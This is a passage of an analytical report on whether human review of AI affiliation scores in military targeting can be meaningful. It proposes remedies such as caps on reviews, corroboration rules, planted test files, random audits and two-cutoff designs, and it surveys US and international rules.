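The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, five days before the Los Angeles Times published the account of the investigation. Oliverio reported that the witnesses' main warning was that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie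 Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The commission also entered +972 Magazine's article on Lavender into the record.

The witnesses therefore could not speak for the people who had handled the Minab target. The Pentagon's investigators had already interviewed those people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late October the Pentagon had not published the results or publicly answered the question in the House Democrats' letter about whether a human had verified the target.

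## The argument that review cannot survive, and the remedies proposed

The reported practice and the experiments suggest a sceptical argument, which is that human review of affiliation scores will fail whatever the regulations require. It has five steps:

1. A cutoff flags more people than a military can investigate.
2. Reviewers who are short of time see little except the score and the data behind it.
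3. Reviewers without independent evidence defer to the software.
4. Deferential review removes few wrong names, so the list is almost as inaccurate afterwards as before.
5. Such review is therefore not meaningful.

This argument fairly describes the review that +972 Magazine's sources reported for Lavender. But each step in it depends on how a military runs its system, and each has a possible remedy. No published trial appears to have tested these remedies in real targeting, so the case for them rests on reasoning, simpler experiments and practice in other fields.

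### More names than analysts can check

An officer sets the cutoff, so the length of the list is a choice. A military could cap the number of names reviewers may approve in a day. It could also set the cutoff so that the software flags only as many people as analysts have time to investigate.

Suppose a unit has 20 analysts who each spend ten hours a day on review, and a proper investigation takes five hours, so they can investigate 40 people a day. If the software flags 400, a cap of 40 approvals would still let the analysts skim every file for half an hour and approve the 40 that looked most convincing. Tying the cutoff to the unit's capacity would send them only the 40 people with the highest scores, leaving five hours for each. The unit would also need a fixed minimum score, because otherwise hiring more analysts would lower the cutoff.

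B. said that officers lowered the cutoff when the list ran short. Under a capacity rule with a minimum score, a short list would instead mean fewer strikes.

The rule has a military disadvantage because, in the example, 360 flagged people a day are not investigated, and some of them are fighters. Lawyers disagree about whether a military may shorten the checks to investigate more people. Wolf's test of feasibility would let a commander argue that a short check was all the unit could manage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military may not "manufacture the very time pressure" that it then uses to excuse skipped precautions. On that view, the commander's argument fails if his own choice of software caused the shortage of time.

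Human Rights Watch also wants the speed and scale of these systems to stay within users' "cognitive capacities", which implies a cap, but it gives no number.

An outsider can check whether a cap is being followed by counting approvals. But superiors would also notice the cap quickly, because it would leave aircraft without targets on days when they want more strikes. A military could make the cap harder to abandon by allowing only a senior commander to raise it, in writing and with a reason, so that the decision doesn't fall to an officer whose superiors are demanding more targets.

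### Nothing to compare the score with

Extra time helps only if reviewers can find evidence that the software did not use. A military could therefore require corroboration in every file before a name goes to a commander. The Israeli military reportedly had such a rule and weakened it at the start of the war.

An example shows why a military might do that. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flagged people are members, and analysts can corroborate 60 percent of the members and, by mistake, 5 percent of the others. The rule leaves 540 members and five non-members on the list. Precision rises from 90 to 99 percent, but the rule also removes 360 members from the list, at least until more evidence appears. The loss would probably be greatest among junior members, about whom an agency often knows little beyond their phone records.

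Wolf's weaker alternative is for the reviewer to check whether the result looks plausible from the software's own data. He expects the value of this check to depend on the reviewer's time, training and working hours, and on how easy the software is to understand. The check takes less time than searching for corroboration, but it cannot reveal facts missing from the data.

Labelling the origin of each piece of intelligence would be much easier. Commanders could then see which items came from an algorithm. The reports that reached senior Israeli commanders reportedly did not show this. Human Rights Watch warns that the weakness of a statistical inference may be hidden from the person using it and may not show in later reports. Blanchard and Bruun similarly say that relying on AI early in targeting can obscure how a decision to use force was made. They count audit trails among the safeguards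 that suit both autonomous weapons and decision support.

A label has to stay with the information as it moves. Suppose software flags a man, an analyst enters him in a database as a "suspected member", and a colleague quotes the database in an intelligence report. Another officer may assume the report came from a human source and count it as corroboration of the software's score, although everything in it comes from that score. Software can copy a label from file to file automatically, but it cannot label what people say on the phone or retype from memory.

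Labels delay a strike very little, so the need for speed is a poor reason to drop them. A military might still dislike them because, after a mistaken strike, they would show investigators how little evidence the commander had.

### Deference to the software

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed training as a remedy for automation bias through the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of voluntary commitments from 2023. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand the technology's limitations. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, also calls for training throughout a system's life.

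Training may have helped the West Point cadets resist wrong advice, but their resistance does not establish that it did. Training also cannot give reviewers evidence that is missing from a file. Militaries bear most of its cost before a war, and they are tempted to shorten the training when they suddenly need hundreds of reviewers.

Dorsey also warns of anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgements towards it, and of commanders losing skill as they repeatedly follow recommendations. A military could counter both by having analysts read the evidence and record "member", "not a member" or "cannot tell", with a reason, before they see the software's score. If an analyst disagreed with the score, the case would go to a second analyst.

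The West Point experiment used this order for all participants, so it cannot show how much the order helped. The method would also have a flaw in a real unit, because the analyst would know that the software had flagged everyone in her queue. The unit could hide which people the software had flagged by mixing in files on people who scored below the cutoff. If those made up one file in five, analysts would have 25 percent more files to read, and they would be searching the private records of people whom the military had no reason to suspect.

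Planted test cases would directly measure how much reviewers defer to the system. Each would be a file on someone whose status investigators have already established, such as a civilian the system once flagged by mistake. Reviewers would not know which files were tests, and the software would remove the tests before any name reached a commander. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

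If reviewers reject 60 of 200 planted wrong flags, they catch about 30 percent of such errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 37 percent. The tests must also include correct flags, or a reviewer who rejected everyone would get a perfect score. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, since people search less carefully for things they rarely find.

If one file in 20 were a test, the tests would take about 5 percent of reviewers' time. Finding enough realistic files with known answers would be harder, particularly once reviewers began to recognise the old ones. A commander might also not want a record showing that reviewers missed 70 percent of known errors, and could stop the tests without anyone outside the unit noticing.

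### Errors that pass through review

A military can measure the errors that remain on the list even if its reviewers keep deferring. In a random deep audit, a separate team picks approved names at random and fully investigates each person before any strike on them. If the team finds too many errors, the military stops using the list until someone finds the cause.

Suppose the rule is to halt if more than five of 100 audited names are wrong.

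| True share of wrong names on the list | Chance that the audit triggers a halt |
|---|---|
| 2% | About 2% |
| 5% | About 38% |
| 10% | About 94% |

A much smaller audit would be of little use, because if one name in ten were wrong, an audit of ten names would still find no errors 35 percent of the time. At five hours a name, auditing 100 names takes 500 hours, while investigating everyone on Lavender's reported peak list would take 185,000. Audits can therefore show whether review works in far less time than a full investigation, but unless they lead to a halt, they do nothing for civilians whose files aren't audited.

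The early check of several hundred people flagged by Lavender was similar to an audit. But according to the sources, the military used the result to expand its reliance on the system, and none of them described a result that would have made it stop.

Human Rights Watch objects to testing how a system behaves by using it on real people in combat, and argues that withdrawing a system fielded too early is not a sufficient safeguard. This objection is strong against audits that begin after the first strikes, but weaker against a trial in which the software flags people, investigators check whether the flags are correct, and nobody acts on them until the error rate is known. An error rate measured in peacetime may not hold in a war, so the audits would have to continue during the fighting.

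Errors are likely to increase when war changes people's behaviour or when officers lower the cutoff, so a halt would tend to come when commanders most want targets. An officer who had to order the halt would face the same pressure as the reviewers. An automatic halt that only a commander outside the unit could lift would be harder to block. The auditors should also report to someone the military does not judge by the number of strikes.

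### Whether choosing the cutoff is enough

A defender of these systems could concede that reviewers add little but argue that officers exercised human judgement when they looked at measured error rates and chose the cutoff.

That choice cannot take into account what an inquiry would reveal about one man, such as that he has given his phone to his brother. It can replace verification of each target only if nothing anyone could feasibly learn about a target would change the decision.

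That condition can be met, or nearly met. A Patriot battery in automatic mode may have only seconds to stop an incoming ballistic missile, and few harmless objects move like one. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Wolf's example of uniforms in a conventional war also nearly meets the condition, because the chance that a person in enemy uniform is not a soldier may be small enough to ignore.

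A man asleep at home with a high affiliation score does not meet the condition, because an hour's inquiry could change the decision. The reply is even weaker if officers lowered the cutoff because they ran short of names, without measuring the error rate among the people they added.

A sceptic could accept that all these remedies would work and still doubt that they would last. The Israeli military reportedly relaxed its corroboration rule when the war began, and the Pentagon had cut most of its civilian-protection staff before the strike on the school in Minab. This version of the argument is harder to answer because it concerns what militaries do under pressure. It is a reason to prefer safeguards that a single officer cannot switch off, but it does not show that good review is impossible.

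### Two cutoffs and no automatic approval

One such safeguard uses the score to decide how much attention a file gets, but never to approve a target. The software closes files that score below the lower of two cutoffs. Between the cutoffs, one analyst looks for corroboration and drops the name if there is none. Above the upper cutoff, two analysts investigate separately. A name goes to a commander only if the analysts have found enough evidence.

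The table applies this design to the first section's invented population of a million people, using the same looser and stricter thresholds.

| Score | What happens | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower cutoff | The file closes | 2,000 | 980,100 |
| Between the cutoffs | One analyst looks for corroboration | 3,000 | 8,910 |
| Above the upper cutoff | Two analysts investigate separately | 5,000 | 990 |

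If the software approved everyone above the upper cutoff, 990 non-members would become targets. Automatic rejection would miss 2,000 members, some of whom may go on to kill people. But the military can reopen a closed file when new evidence arrives, whereas it cannot reverse a strike.

The design would still take about 72,000 hours of work if each file in the middle group took one hour and each of the two analysts spent five hours on every file in the top group. That is 20 days for 300 analysts working 12 hours a day. A military that could not wait that long would have to raise the cutoffs or start with the highest scores.

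Breast cancer screening offers a tested example of using scores to direct human attention. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists made every decision to clear a woman or call her back.

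Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to a January 2026 report by ecancer.

The trial shows that a score can save experts' time without reducing their accuracy. It was more cautious than the two-cutoff design, because a person read even the lowest-scoring images. The radiologists also had better evidence than a targeting analyst may have, because they looked at the tissue itself, whereas phone records show a person's role only indirectly.

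Cancer screening also provides better feedback than targeting. When a radiologist calls a woman back, further images and sometimes a biopsy usually settle whether she has cancer. A missed tumour may cause symptoms before the next appointment, and researchers can count such cases. The trial could therefore measure both kinds of error. A military may never learn whether a man it killed was a militant, or hear again of a militant it wrongly cleared. Unlike tumours, fighters can also change their behaviour to avoid detection if they learn what raises their scores.

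### The military case for speed

Most of these remedies slow a military down, and in some battles the slower side loses. According to NDTV, the US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 predicts that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". A rocket launcher can move within minutes of firing. If checking the target takes longer, the crew may get away, fire again and kill soldiers or civilians.

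Armies also expect speed to make a small force more effective. Human Rights Watch describes ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tried out during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Its promoters said it could shorten targeting from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. Neither claim shows how often the army would choose the right target.

Militaries can speed up targeting without shortening verification. Suppose analysts once needed ten hours to find a target and five to verify it. Software that finds the target in a minute cuts the total from 15 hours to about five, even with the full check. Verification then takes almost all of that time, so a commander who wants to go even faster has to shorten it. Yossi Sariel would have called verification part of the "human bottleneck".

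The case for speed is strongest when a target is moving or about to attack, and a military could exempt such cases from a daily cap. The exemption would need a narrow definition, because otherwise officers could call every target urgent.

Human review can also make a decision worse. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew overrode a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

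The case is good evidence that adding a person doesn't always make an attack safer. But it is poor evidence for faster approval, since the crew had only minutes to decide and their stress contributed to the mistake. The crew also decided to attack despite machine data that pointed to a civilian, whereas a reviewer who rejects a flag overrides the machine to prevent an attack.

A rule that allowed an attack only when both the machine and the crew had identified a threat would have spared the airliner. The same rule would let a reviewer remove a man from a target list but not add one whom the software had classified as a civilian. A ship's captain could not always follow it, because the ship could be lost if the machine misclassified an attacking jet as an airliner. A military deciding whether to bomb a man at home risks much less by requiring the software and the reviewer to agree.

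### What US rules require

US rules on human oversight mostly concern weapons. The main one, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), appears not to apply to software that only recommends targets. NOTUS reports that the directive also does not cover the use of AI or set specific testing procedures for it.

In June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of the 2023 text, due in early September. The deadline has passed, but no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest available. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the order also requires a review every year after the rewrite.

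CSIS, a Washington research institute, discusses treating the entire kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition and could bring decision support software under the directive.

Gallego warned in June that rapidly rewriting the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

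Companies that supply AI can limit its use through their contracts, but a government can pressure them to lift those limits. Liang reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover a target list that a person approves.

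### International commitments and proposals

The 2023 Political Declaration covers decision support because it applies to military AI in general, but it is not legally binding. Its provision on automation bias calls for training and sets no minimum review time or limit on errors.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has made separate proposals for autonomous weapons and for decision support. At the Geneva talks in November 2026, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those with unpredictable effects. It would limit the targets, area and operating time of other autonomous weapons and require an effective way to deactivate them. These rules would not apply to software whose recommendations a person approves.

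Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Blanchard and Bruun report that the Red Cross wants these reviews to include decision support systems that are part of a weapon platform or that influence how a military uses weapons. An affiliation score that helps to decide whom to attack would arguably qualify, but states have not systematically addressed whether Article 36 applies to this software. A review before deployment could expose poor test results, but it would not catch an officer who later lowered the cutoff unless that change required a new review.

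Human Rights Watch goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have put safeguards in place. Its proposal covers decision support and leaves autonomous weapons to a separate treaty campaign. It does not settle whether a score that only opens an investigation counts as "the basis" for a decision, so it may or may not allow the two-cutoff design. Human Rights Watch also wants to exclude data gathered in ways that infringe on human rights, which could rule out scores built on mass surveillance, however carefully people reviewed them.

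It wrote these proposals for informal exchanges on military AI that the UN General Assembly had arranged for June 2026 in Geneva. The topic was broad enough to include decision support. Because the exchanges were informal, they could help states prepare rules but not create binding ones.

In November 2026 states took a more formal step on autonomous weapons, agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but leaving open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The 128 parties to the convention under which the talks take place decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The conference president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Al Bayan reports that about 100 countries supported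 talks on binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was enough.

The November decision does not cover decision-support systems. A 2024 working definition from the Geneva talks, which Dorsey quotes, covers only weapons that engage a target "without intervention by a human user".

Blanchard and Bruun noted in 2025 that no international forum was dedicated to decision support, and they set out three options for states. Adding the subject to the talks on autonomous weapons would draw on a decade of expertise, but it could dilute those talks or cover only the few systems that most resemble weapons. A new process could examine the software properly, but it would take more time and money and risk creating conflicting rules. States could also take no specific approach. Dorsey favours widening the existing discussions. For now, militaries that use affiliation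 scores have a general duty to verify their targets, but no international rule specifies how much evidence a reviewer must see.
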